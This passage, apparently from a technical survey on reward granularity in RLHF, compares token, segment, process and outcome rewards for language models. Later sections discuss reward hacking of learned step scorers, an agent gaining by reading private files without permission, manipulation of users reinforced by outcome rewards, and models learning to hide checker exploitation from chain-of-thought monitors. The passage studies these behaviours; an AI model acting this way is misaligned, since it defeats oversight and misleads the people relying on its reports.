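A second experiment comes closer. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier $P$ as the judge. The ordinary version received $1 - P(y)$ at the end. The finer version received, after each sentence, the drop in toxicity that the sentence had caused:

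$$P(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \dots, y_j).$$

These differences add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the full text, so both versions reward the same outcome and differ mainly in when the reward arrives. The toxicity of the worst of four samples, averaged across prompts, was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent, with a perplexity of 9.77 instead of 11.75 (lower is better).

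This is good evidence that where the reward is placed matters, but the setting was favorable because continuations had at most 48 tokens and a classifier can usually recognize a toxic sentence without context. Missing information still needed a score for the whole answer, because an answer that leaves out a warning, for example, has no bad sentence to mark.

### Token rewards from a DPO model

Reinforced Token Optimization needs no new labels. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first train a DPO model on ordinary preference pairs and then use its token rewards to train another copy with PPO. Each token receives

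$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and the last token also receives a score from a small whole-response reward model. The second term is the usual KL penalty. The whole-response score is there partly because it keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short.

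They trained Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback preference data and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks in which a language model compares answers. The rates below include the benchmarks' corrections for length or style.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO with a whole-response reward | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| DPO-based rewards at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
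| The same rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| The same rewards, paid at the end of the response | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Rewards at every token, total equal to the whole-response score | 27.5% | 19.2% |

In the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards from the final token's reward, so the DPO model affected the timing of the reward but not its total. Nearly all of the gain remained. The token version also matched ordinary PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data.

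Redistributing a fixed total reward within a response doesn't change which model is best under the objective, because the objective depends only on the total. The benefit must therefore come from more efficient learning. This also explains how the method can work even if DPO's token rewards often miss the actual error. A score that falls near where the response starts to go wrong is useful for training, even if it falls a few words early.

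A DPO model trained on poor preferences would presumably pass on its mistakes, which is one reason to keep $\beta_1$ small. These results concern general chat quality and give little evidence of how well the token rewards would work on text unlike the preference data.

### Learning a reward for each segment

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that single tokens are too small to reward separately. They split responses into short, semantically complete segments of varying length and train a reward model to score each one. They train it on standard preferences between whole responses, so nobody has to label segments. The resulting chat models performed competitively on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

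Scoring segments avoids scoring words like "the" and "of" separately, but the preference labels can only be used to check whether the segment scores together favor the response that people preferred, not whether any one score is right. If true and false sentences tend to appear in the same answers, a reward model can rank those answers correctly while giving low scores to the wrong segments. It can therefore get good benchmark results whether or not its segment scores are right.

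### Dividing a finished score by Shapley values

Another approach takes the whole-response score as given and divides it among the parts. SCAR, a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues, does this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. If $v(S)$ is the score of the response with only the parts in $S$ included, and there are $n$ parts in all, part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

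A part's share is the average amount it adds to the score when the parts are included one at a time in random order. The shares always sum to the score of the full response minus the score of an empty one.

Averaging over orders handles repetition better than deleting parts. Suppose two sentences give the same warning, and the score rises by 1 whether the response includes one or both. Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so a deletion test would credit neither. Each has a Shapley value of 0.5, because each comes before the other in half of the orders. A part can also receive a negative share of a positive total. In the Moon example, the false sentence would get −0.5 if the sentence scores simply added up.

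A response split into three sentences has 8 combinations to score, but one split into 30 tokens has more than a billion, so any practical version has to approximate the calculation. The reward model must also score incomplete responses, which may differ greatly from its training data. Chen and colleagues, who used SCAR as a baseline for S2T-RLHF, point out that SCAR's credits depend closely on the reward model's scores and can be sensitive to noise in them. In their setup, a SCAR training step took 27.0 seconds, compared with 11.7 for ordinary RLHF.

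### Sentences first, then tokens

S2T-RLHF also divides one whole-response score, but in two stages. To estimate how much each sentence matters, it deletes one word from the sentence, has the reward model score the altered response, and repeats this with up to three different words. It uses the changes in the score and in the sentence's internal representation to fit a vector $v_i$ that describes what the reward model responds to in that sentence.

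A rule based on Nash bargaining, another way of dividing a joint gain, turns these vectors into shares. The method looks for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ (unrelated to the KL penalty) such that

$$u_i = v_i \cdot \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad u_i \beta_i = 1,$$

and each sentence's share is $u_i$ divided by the sum of all the $u$'s. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens. If $w_t$ is a token's final weight, $\bar{w}$ the average weight and $A$ the advantage of the whole response, the token receives

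$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar{w})\big].$$

The clipping keeps any one token from dominating the update. Here $\lambda$ sets how far the credit may depart from uniform.

In the Moon example, this formula can reinforce the false sentence less than the others, but it can't penalize that sentence when the whole answer scores above average. The weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the whole response's. With $A = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a token in the false sentence gets at least +0.1, even if its weight is zero.

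Chen and colleagues used S2T-RLHF to train Gemma-2-9B on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. A separate reward model scored S2T-RLHF above ordinary RLHF in 51.1% of comparisons and below it in 39.5%. The margin over SCAR was only 45.8% to 44.1%. With a smaller Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat RLHF by 58.1% to 28.4% and SCAR by 45.6% to 35.3%.

The bargaining seems to contribute little to these wins. In an ablation, the full method beat RLHF by 53.3% to 38.3%, while a version that gave every sentence an equal share won by 51.4% to 38.8%. Estimating the sentences' influence took most of the extra time, which brought a training step to 21.2 seconds.

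### How fine should credit be?

Chen and colleagues' main claim is about stability, and it supports using larger units. Late in training, the version that refined only token credit drifted further from the reference model than the version that refined only sentence credit (an average KL divergence of 0.0090 against 0.0062). Token-only credit was also more erratic at high learning rates. In one illustrative run, SCAR and a method that divides reward according to the reward model's attention both fell to negative rewards and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF did not.

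The evidence that S2T-RLHF trains more smoothly than RLHF is weaker than it looks from the averages. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.0113 per step under RLHF and 0.0010 under S2T-RLHF. The difference between these averages is smaller than the reported spread for either method, which was 0.034 for RLHF and 0.013 for S2T-RLHF.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, that token rewards work better than sentence rewards. Both results can hold, because "sentence-level" means different things in the two studies. Zhong and colleagues' sentence version held back existing token rewards until the end of the sentence, which delays the signal without making it less noisy. Chen and colleagues divided a single noisy score, and each additional division gave the reward model's errors another way to affect training. The source of the token scores may therefore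 matter more than their number.

Some methods derive token weights from the model being trained, without a reward model. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) studies this for LoRA, a common method that saves memory by freezing the model's original parameters and training a small adapter. Weighting tokens by their unlikelihood concentrated almost all the credit on a few of them, the equivalent of about 5% of the response. ARCA instead weights each token by how much the adapter changes the model's internal state at that token, which spread the credit over the equivalent of about a third of the response.

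On 200 held-out math problems, uniform credit still had the highest accuracy, at 62.0%, compared with 59.0% for ARCA and 52.0% for weighting by unlikeliness. With four tries per problem, the model solved 68.0% when trained with ARCA and 67.5% with uniform credit. The test shows that credit can look more informative without improving the model. It doesn't show whether ARCA or uniform credit is better, because it used one small model and one random seed, and a gap of three percentage points is only six problems.

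*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) goes further. During reinforcement learning on math, it trains only on the 20% of tokens where the model's next-token entropy was highest, on the theory that the reasoning can branch there. This worked about as well as training on every token for a smaller model, and better for larger ones. Lafuente-Mercado's comparison included weighting tokens by a related signal, the drop in entropy after each token. This gave 60.0% accuracy with one try and 70.0% with four, against 62.0% and 67.5% for uniform credit. These results give no sign of a large advantage at that scale, but they aren't a replication, because the method measures something slightly different and never drops tokens outright.

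Selecting tokens by entropy could be a poor choice for safety. In the two-token example, the base model turns back from a compliant opening only 5% of the time. The entropy of that choice is about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 choice. A rule that keeps only the most uncertain tokens might well drop this one, even though it is where the model would have to learn to recover.

### The unit of the probability ratio

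PPO and GRPO multiply the advantage by the ratio $\rho_t$, which corrects for changes in the model since it sampled the response. The unit for this ratio can differ from the unit of reward. GRPO, for example, gives one reward to the whole response but calculates and clips a separate ratio for every token.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (2025) replaces these with a single ratio for the response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

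$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right)^{1/T} = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose one token in a 100-token response has doubled in probability and the others haven't changed. If the advantage is positive, GRPO with the usual limit of 0.2 drops that token from the update and keeps the other 99. The sequence ratio is $2^{1/100}$, or about 1.007, and clipping now keeps or drops the response as a whole. (Since this ratio varies so much less, it also needs a much narrower limit.)

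The change was meant to make training more stable. A token's ratio is based on a single sampled token, so it can be very noisy, and the reward it corrects belongs to the whole response. This argument concerns how to correct for an outdated sample and doesn't show that whole-response *rewards* are better. A developer could reward each sentence separately and still use one ratio for the full sequence, or use one reward with a separate ratio for each token, as GRPO does.

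### Average quality or safety after a harmful opening

The studies above mostly measured average quality. Rafailov and colleagues tested on summaries, Zhong and colleagues and Yin and colleagues on chat benchmarks, and Lafuente-Mercado on math problems. None of these tests shows whether finer-grained credit teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

The toxicity experiment is the closest thing to a prefill test. GPT-2 had to continue web text it hadn't written, which often led it to produce toxic language. Sentence rewards helped, but avoiding offensive words is much easier than abandoning detailed instructions for something dangerous. Training also started from the same kinds of prompts, so the model had plenty of practice with prefixes like those in the test.

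Chen and colleagues evaluated S2T-RLHF on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but only by which of two answers a reward model rated higher. S2T-RLHF beat RLHF by 52.5% to 43.4% and lost to SCAR by 44.4% to 49.6%. These figures don't give an attack success rate, because the higher-rated answer might still be harmful, or both might be refusals.

Rewarding tokens or segments instead of whole responses probably wouldn't, on its own, make much difference to what a model does after a prefill. If a model opens with compliance only once in a thousand responses, training can reward or penalize what it does next only that often. Finer credit would make the training signal from those responses more precise, but it wouldn't make them more frequent.

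Zhong and colleagues' experiment would be a good basis for checking this. Their token, sentence and end-of-response versions use the same rewards and differ only in when the model receives them. Testing all three on the same harmful openings, once after ordinary training and once after training that includes such openings, would show whether finer credit helps a model recover from them and whether the model first needs practice in doing so.

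## Rewarding the steps or only the result

When a model works through a problem in steps, an outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. Most of the token and segment rewards in the previous section divide up a judgment of the whole response. A process reward is a separate judgment, and it can conflict with the outcome reward, as when a model reaches a right answer through a wrong step.

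### A right answer with a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers wrote the solution below. Suppose it solves this problem half the time, so that a right answer has an advantage of 0.5.

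| Step | Outcome reward, credit per token | Process reward, label |
|---|---|---|
| He goes out 3 times and changes masks 2 times, so 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. | +0.5 | Correct |
| Since "there are 2 days in a day", that makes 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days. | +0.5 | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | +0.5 | Incorrect |

The outcome reward makes the nonsense about days more likely. Unlike the false sentence in the Moon example, it doesn't lower the score. As long as the arithmetic that follows is correct, no number of samples will teach the model to drop the nonsense.

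The process reward penalizes the second step. It also penalizes the final line, because Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect.

### Similar answers, fewer wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback by training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In their simplest process method, they trained the model to imitate complete human-written solutions. In their simplest outcome method, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and trained the model on those that reached the right answer. They also trained reward models on labels for either results or steps, then used these models to select solutions for further training and at test time.

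| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers only, outcome-trained reward model selects at test time | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome-trained reward model, no human solutions | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

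The usual summary, that process feedback gives similar accuracy with fewer reasoning errors, comes from the first two rows. The error rates for steps are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the two raters often disagreed. The 11.4% rate would be 4.8% if both raters had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough, and the range for the 19.8% rate is wider.

The last two rows compare the two kinds of label more directly, and their results hardly differ. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome-trained reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognizing a sound step is probably easier for such a model than working out the answer itself, so the outcome labels taught it to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to math, where wrong steps seldom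 lead to right answers.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied only the reward models and left the model that writes the solutions unchanged. They measured how well a reward model could pick the best of many solutions. Labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, and stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. The process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. It picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

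On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, the process reward model chose the right answer from 100 solutions per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labeled. Step labels again worked better than result labels.

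They attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong adds little information, while a step label shows where the error is. They think Uesato and colleagues saw no such gap because step labels for only 1,560 solutions were too few. But it is much easier for a reward model to pick from solutions that a fixed model has already written than to guide training, because a model in training can learn to write whatever the reward model overrates.

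### Cheaper labels and checked answers

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. Several methods, including Math-Shepherd (2024), have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a variant that adds the discounted correctness of the finished solution to each step's own score. The addition helps the scorer predict success, but it would also raise the score of Tyrion's false sentence.

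Formal proofs offer stricter labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a step scorer on proofs written both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check in full. A proof counts as correct if the Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match it, so the labels still depend partly on a model's judgment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks each step against declared types. The model being trained then has no learned scorer to exploit, but a step can have the right type and still be wrong.

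DeepSeek-R1 (2025), an open-weight reasoning model, was trained with outcome rewards from a program that checked its answers. Agrawal and colleagues cite it as an example of this approach. They explain that GRPO with checked answers is efficient and relatively stable because it needs neither a reward model nor a value function, and that its reward reflects actual correctness. A learned step scorer would add another large model and another source of error.

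### Converting result data into step rewards

Result data may contain more information about steps than it appears to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start with $n$ solutions, each labeled only with its total reward $R_i$. They assume that this total is the sum of unseen step rewards, and fit a function $\hat r$ whose step scores add up to the known totals:

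$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_{i,h}, a_{i,h}) - R_i \Big)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $a_{i,h}$ is step $h$ of solution $i$, and $s_{i,h}$ is the situation before it. Errors can cancel in the sum, for example if one step scores 0.3 too high and the next 0.3 too low. But when many solutions pass through the same situation and then continue differently, the errors would have to cancel in every combination. Errors that do are harmless because they don't change any solution's total.

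Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a new model $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted scores predict. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, the two differ by at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $C$ measures coverage. The coverage condition is that the data must contain every step the new model might take, in the same situation, and not much more rarely than the new model takes it. The data doesn't have to contain the new model's complete solutions.

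The difference can be enormous. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. If the choices in the data were made at random and the new model always takes the first option, then $C$ is 2, but only about one in a billion solutions in the data matches the new model's at every step. However, the amount of data needed for a given guarantee also grows with $H^3$, which is 27,000 here, so it can be large even when $C$ is small.

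For language models, the result is weaker evidence that step labels are unnecessary than its reputation suggests. When a model writes token by token, the situation at each step is the entire prefix, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a situation after that word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every step is then as demanding as covering every complete response.

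The method also recovers only what affects the total. A final-answer check gives Tyrion's solution full marks, so the method could not find the false sentence however much of this data it had.

### Why advantages work and Q-values can fail

Researchers can estimate the value of a step directly if they can restart a model from any point in a solution. Let $\mu$ be a fixed model that finishes the solutions. The Q-value, $Q^\mu(s,a)$, is the average reward when $\mu$ continues after step $a$, and $V^\mu(s)$ is the average reward when it continues from $s$, the state before that step. The advantage of the step is the difference, $A^\mu = Q^\mu - V^\mu$, as in the one-step column of the first section's table.

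Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of *any* model $\mu$ make a valid process reward. If we add up the advantages that a new model collects, we get its expected reward minus the expected reward of $\mu$. Since the expected reward of $\mu$ is constant, whichever model maximizes the sum also maximizes the true reward.

Q-values have no such guarantee, although Math-Shepherd and similar methods estimate them. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a model first chooses between two routes. The first route gives a reward of 1 for a good finish and 0 for a bad one, and the second gives 2/3 and 1/2. The model $\mu$ takes the first route and always finishes badly.

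| Solution | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second route, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model trained on Q-values would take the second route and lose a third of the reward. Q-values reward the model for the second route's expected result when it enters the route, and again for the actual result. Advantages reward only the improvement at each step. The counterexample shows that Q-values can mislead training, but not how often this happens in practice.

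### When step rewards preserve the best result

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the general condition under which step rewards favor the right actions. At every point in a task, any action that maximizes the total of the remaining step rewards must also maximize the final outcome. When this holds, a single step's score can look misleading without doing harm.

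Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, always meets this condition. A developer assigns a number $\Phi$, the potential, to each point in the solution, with zero at the end, and adds to each step's ordinary reward the change

$$\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t.$$

Without discounting, the changes in potential over a full solution sum to minus the starting potential, which is the same for every solution to the problem.

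Suppose a quick method solves a problem 60% of the time and a careful one 90%. A scorer based on visible progress gives the first quick step 0.5 and the first careful step 0.1. If training adds these scores to the outcome reward, the quick method averages 1.1 and the careful one 1.0, so training favors the worse method. If the scores are instead used as potentials, starting from zero, the quick method gains 0.5 at its first step and loses 0.5 by the end, for an average total of 0.6. The careful method gains and loses 0.1, for an average total of 0.9. The scores then change the timing of the reward but not its total. For written solutions, advantages are the special case in which the potential is the expected reward of $\mu$.

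Wu and colleagues tested the condition in a game where a model pays to consult unreliable tools before it guesses a hidden answer. They could compute the best strategy exactly. Small models trained on either the outcome or a shaped reward came closest to that strategy. Models trained on a score for immediate progress came closest to the strategy of planning only one tool call ahead.

Wu and colleagues also varied how much later progress counted toward an earlier action, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Violations of the ordering condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. The trained models had already switched from mostly short-sighted to mostly optimal choices between 0.50 and 0.70, the same range in which the reward began to satisfy the condition more often than not. This is good evidence that the condition predicts what models learn, but the scores came from hand-written formulas, and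 a learned scorer's errors are less regular.

### Step rewards in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of calculations that matched a human-written solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much longer.

| Reward | Right final answers |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
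| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |

The ten-point gap between the pure rewards is large for a test with 1,319 questions, although repeating the training might give a different gap. The gap doesn't show that credit for individual steps helped, because the process reward is a single number for the whole solution and GRPO gives every token in the solution the same advantage. The two rewards differ in the information that number contains.

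Part of the gain may come from fewer ties between samples. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five of its samples fail 59% of the time, and the outcome reward then provides no signal. Those samples will often still differ in their share of correct calculations. Unlike the outcome reward, the process reward also uses intermediate numbers from human solutions.

Palandye and colleagues found that, on 45 questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 60% for the mixture with 90% process reward. These results contradict the claim in their abstract that step rewards made the reasoning more valid. The process-only model wrote the longest solutions and often contradicted itself. A reward that checks only the calculations would probably give Tyrion's solution full marks too, since both calculations are right.

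### How models game a step scorer

Using a learned scorer introduces a larger problem, because the scores can rise without the model getting more answers right. Agrawal and colleagues trained models using the product of a process reward model's step scores as the reward. On a set of hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed. The solutions had neatly numbered steps and plausible local reasoning but contained fundamental errors. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 31.2% of GSM8K, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO.

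Scoring the solutions with a second model revealed the gaming. They averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's. Comparing scorers this way could warn developers of gaming even where nobody knows the right answer, provided the scorers don't have the same weaknesses.

Process reward models are also least reliable on hard problems, where developers need them most. Agrawal and colleagues found that scores matched correctness reasonably well on a standard test set, but many correct solutions got low scores on a much harder one. On those harder problems, a model trained on the scores may learn to avoid sound reasoning that the reward model scores too low.

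### Letting the checked answer decide

Agrawal and colleagues' own method, VeriGate, uses step scores only when the final answers give no signal. If some of the sampled solutions to a problem are right and others wrong, training is ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, the process reward model takes over. For step $j$ of solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step on and compares the sum with the rest of the group:

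$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. Every token in the step receives $A_{i,j}$.

VeriGate's reported average gains over GRPO are about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These appear to be averages of relative gains on six benchmarks; the absolute gains average about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 6.7% to 10.0%, a relative gain of 50% that comes from solving one more problem out of 30. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant without step scores, did better than VeriGate on MATH-500 with the smaller model (44.4% against 41.6%).

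The evidence for the gate is stronger. Without it, VeriGate's score on MATH-500 fell to 34.0%, below ordinary GRPO's 39.8%. When Agrawal and colleagues added a gate to training on the product of the scores, accuracy on GSM8K recovered from 31.2% to 71.0%.

The gate limits gaming but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every $c_{i,j}$ in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. The proof doesn't cover a writing habit that raises every *step score* by 0.1, because this adds 0.4 to the sum at the start of a four-step solution but only 0.1 at its last step.

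Summing the scores can also favor longer solutions. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, the first step of a failed solution with four steps scored 0.5 each gets a sum of 2.0, while the first step of a failed solution with two steps scored 0.9 each gets 1.8. The longer solution gets more credit for its first step even though all its steps scored lower. VeriGate uses these sums only on problems where every sample failed, so it relies on the scorer for the problems where the scorer is least accurate.

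### From wrong steps to harmful ones

In math, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so even an outcome reward discourages most wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other settings a bad step can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating a user may raise the user's reported satisfaction, and an outcome reward based on satisfaction would then reinforce the manipulation. They argue, but did not test, that judging each action separately avoids this incentive, because an action's reward then doesn't depend on its later effects on the user's ratings.

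A step can also be harmful in itself. If a response gives working instructions for a weapon and ends with an apology, the apology doesn't undo the instructions. A judge that reads the whole response can take the instructions into account, even though it gives only one score. The important choice for safety is therefore whether the reward covers everything the model did, and a developer can make that choice separately from how finely to divide credit among the steps.

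In math, developers want step rewards that leave the best final result unchanged, as potential-based shaping does, but for safety they may need a penalty that changes which behavior is best. Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time, or 90% if it reads private files without permission. If a shaped penalty of 0.5 is applied for reading the files, it comes back later as a bonus, so the violation still earns 0.9 on average and the honest method 0.7. An ordinary penalty of 0.5 lowers the violation's average to 0.4, which makes the honest method better.

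The usual labels for math steps don't work well for responses that recover from a bad start. Uesato and colleagues count everything after the first mistake as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues stop labeling there. Under either rule, a model that starts a harmful answer gets no reward for turning back. It would get one if each step were rewarded by its advantage. In the two-token example, expected harm after a compliant opening is 0.95, so turning back gets +0.95 and continuing gets −0.05.

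As the previous section noted, finer credit doesn't make compliant openings more frequent in training. Jia and colleagues' bound gives a rough idea of how much their rarity matters. If one response in a thousand has such an opening, a prefill that forces it raises $C$ to about 1,000, so the possible error is about 32 times as large as with full coverage.

A trustworthy check is also harder to find for safety. VeriGate works because a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. A program can also detect whether an agent opened a forbidden file, but usually not whether a paragraph is manipulative or gives meaningful help to an attacker. A learned scorer would have to make those judgments, and without a verified result to compare with its scores, developers might not notice that a model was gaming the scorer.

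Uesato and colleagues caution that the steps in a model's chain of thought don't necessarily represent the computation that produced the answer, so a process reward that penalizes a harmful step might change what the model writes without changing what it does.

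## When training the answer changes the reasoning

People or another model can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If the reward depends on how the reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so developers usually try to score only the answer. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this may not protect the reasoning. When they penalized models for mentioning something in the answer, the models often stopped mentioning it in the reasoning too. The researchers call this feedback spillover.

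In one early experiment, a small Qwen model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, then briefly explain its answer. The reward penalized the word "detector" in the explanation. In some runs the word also disappeared from the reasoning, where it wasn't penalized. The word is harmless, so the effect can occur even when the model has nothing to conceal.

### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

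Let $z$ be the chain of thought and $a$ the answer. The reward is $T - P$, where $T$ pays for solving the task and $P$ is a penalty that depends only on the answer. The probability of the whole response is $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$, so the policy gradient has one term for each part:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,s_z\big]}_{\text{reasoning tokens}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,s_a\big]}_{\text{answer tokens}}$$

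Here $s_z = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ and $s_a = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$ are the directions that make the reasoning and the answer more likely.

The penalty appears in the first term even though the judge never reads the reasoning. The model writes its answer after the reasoning, so some chains of thought lead to penalized answers more often than others, and $-P\,s_z$ makes those chains less likely. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover, and it is ordinary credit assignment, in which earlier tokens receive credit for what follows them.

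The second route, parametric spillover, starts in the answer term. The update $-P\,s_a$ concerns only answer tokens, but it changes the parameters $\theta$ that also produce the reasoning. If $g$ is the average of this update, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g$ changes the log-probability of a given chain of thought by about $\eta\, g \cdot s_z$. This is zero only if $g$ and $s_z$ are perpendicular, which is unlikely when the reasoning and the answer discuss the same things in similar words.

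An invented example shows the conditional route on its own. Suppose a model can solve a task only by reading the solution from the program that checks its answers. In half of its chains of thought the model says openly that it is doing this, and in the other half it is vague. The task reward is always 1, and the penalty is 1 if the answer mentions the checking program.

| Reasoning | Answers that mention the program | Average reward | Credit from the full reward | Credit from the task reward alone |
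|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Vague | 20% | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 |

Training on the full reward makes open reasoning less common, even though open reasoning works just as well for the task. This pressure lasts only as long as open reasoning leads to more penalties. Once the model has learned to leave the program out of its answers regardless of its reasoning, open and vague reasoning earn the same reward. But by then the model may already have a habit of vague reasoning, and the reward would not reverse it.

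### Reward targeting and Mind and Face

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each route. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the reasoning term and leaves the rest of the gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[T\,s_z\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-P)\,s_a\big]$$

This method still trains the reasoning on task success, so it is less drastic than training only on answer tokens. It corresponds to the last column of the table. However, the penalty on the answer changes the parameters that the reasoning and the answer share.

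Mind and Face, which Daniel Kokotajlo originally proposed, trains two models together. The mind writes the reasoning, and the face reads it and writes the answer. Updates to the face can't change the mind's parameters, which prevents spillover through shared parameters. On its own, though, this method still trains the mind on $T - P$, so conditional spillover remains.

With both remedies, the mind trains on $T$ and the face on $T - P$. The penalty can still affect the mind indirectly, because task success depends on what the face does with the reasoning. If the face learns to avoid the penalty in a way that makes it fail the task more often after open reasoning, the task reward will train the mind toward vague reasoning.

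The update in reward targeting is no longer the gradient of the total reward, so it never trains the model to use its reasoning to help the answer avoid the penalty. This is the purpose of the method, but it could make answers worse where a good answer requires planning around the penalty.

### Three tests

Drori and colleagues measured the training reward and the detection rate in each test. The training reward combines task success with the penalty on the answer. The detection rate is how often the check used for that penalty flags the reasoning, and training never uses it. They designed the tasks so that the model would need the penalized behavior to succeed. A high reward with a low detection rate therefore suggests that the behavior continued but no longer appeared in the reasoning. All results are averages over ten runs.

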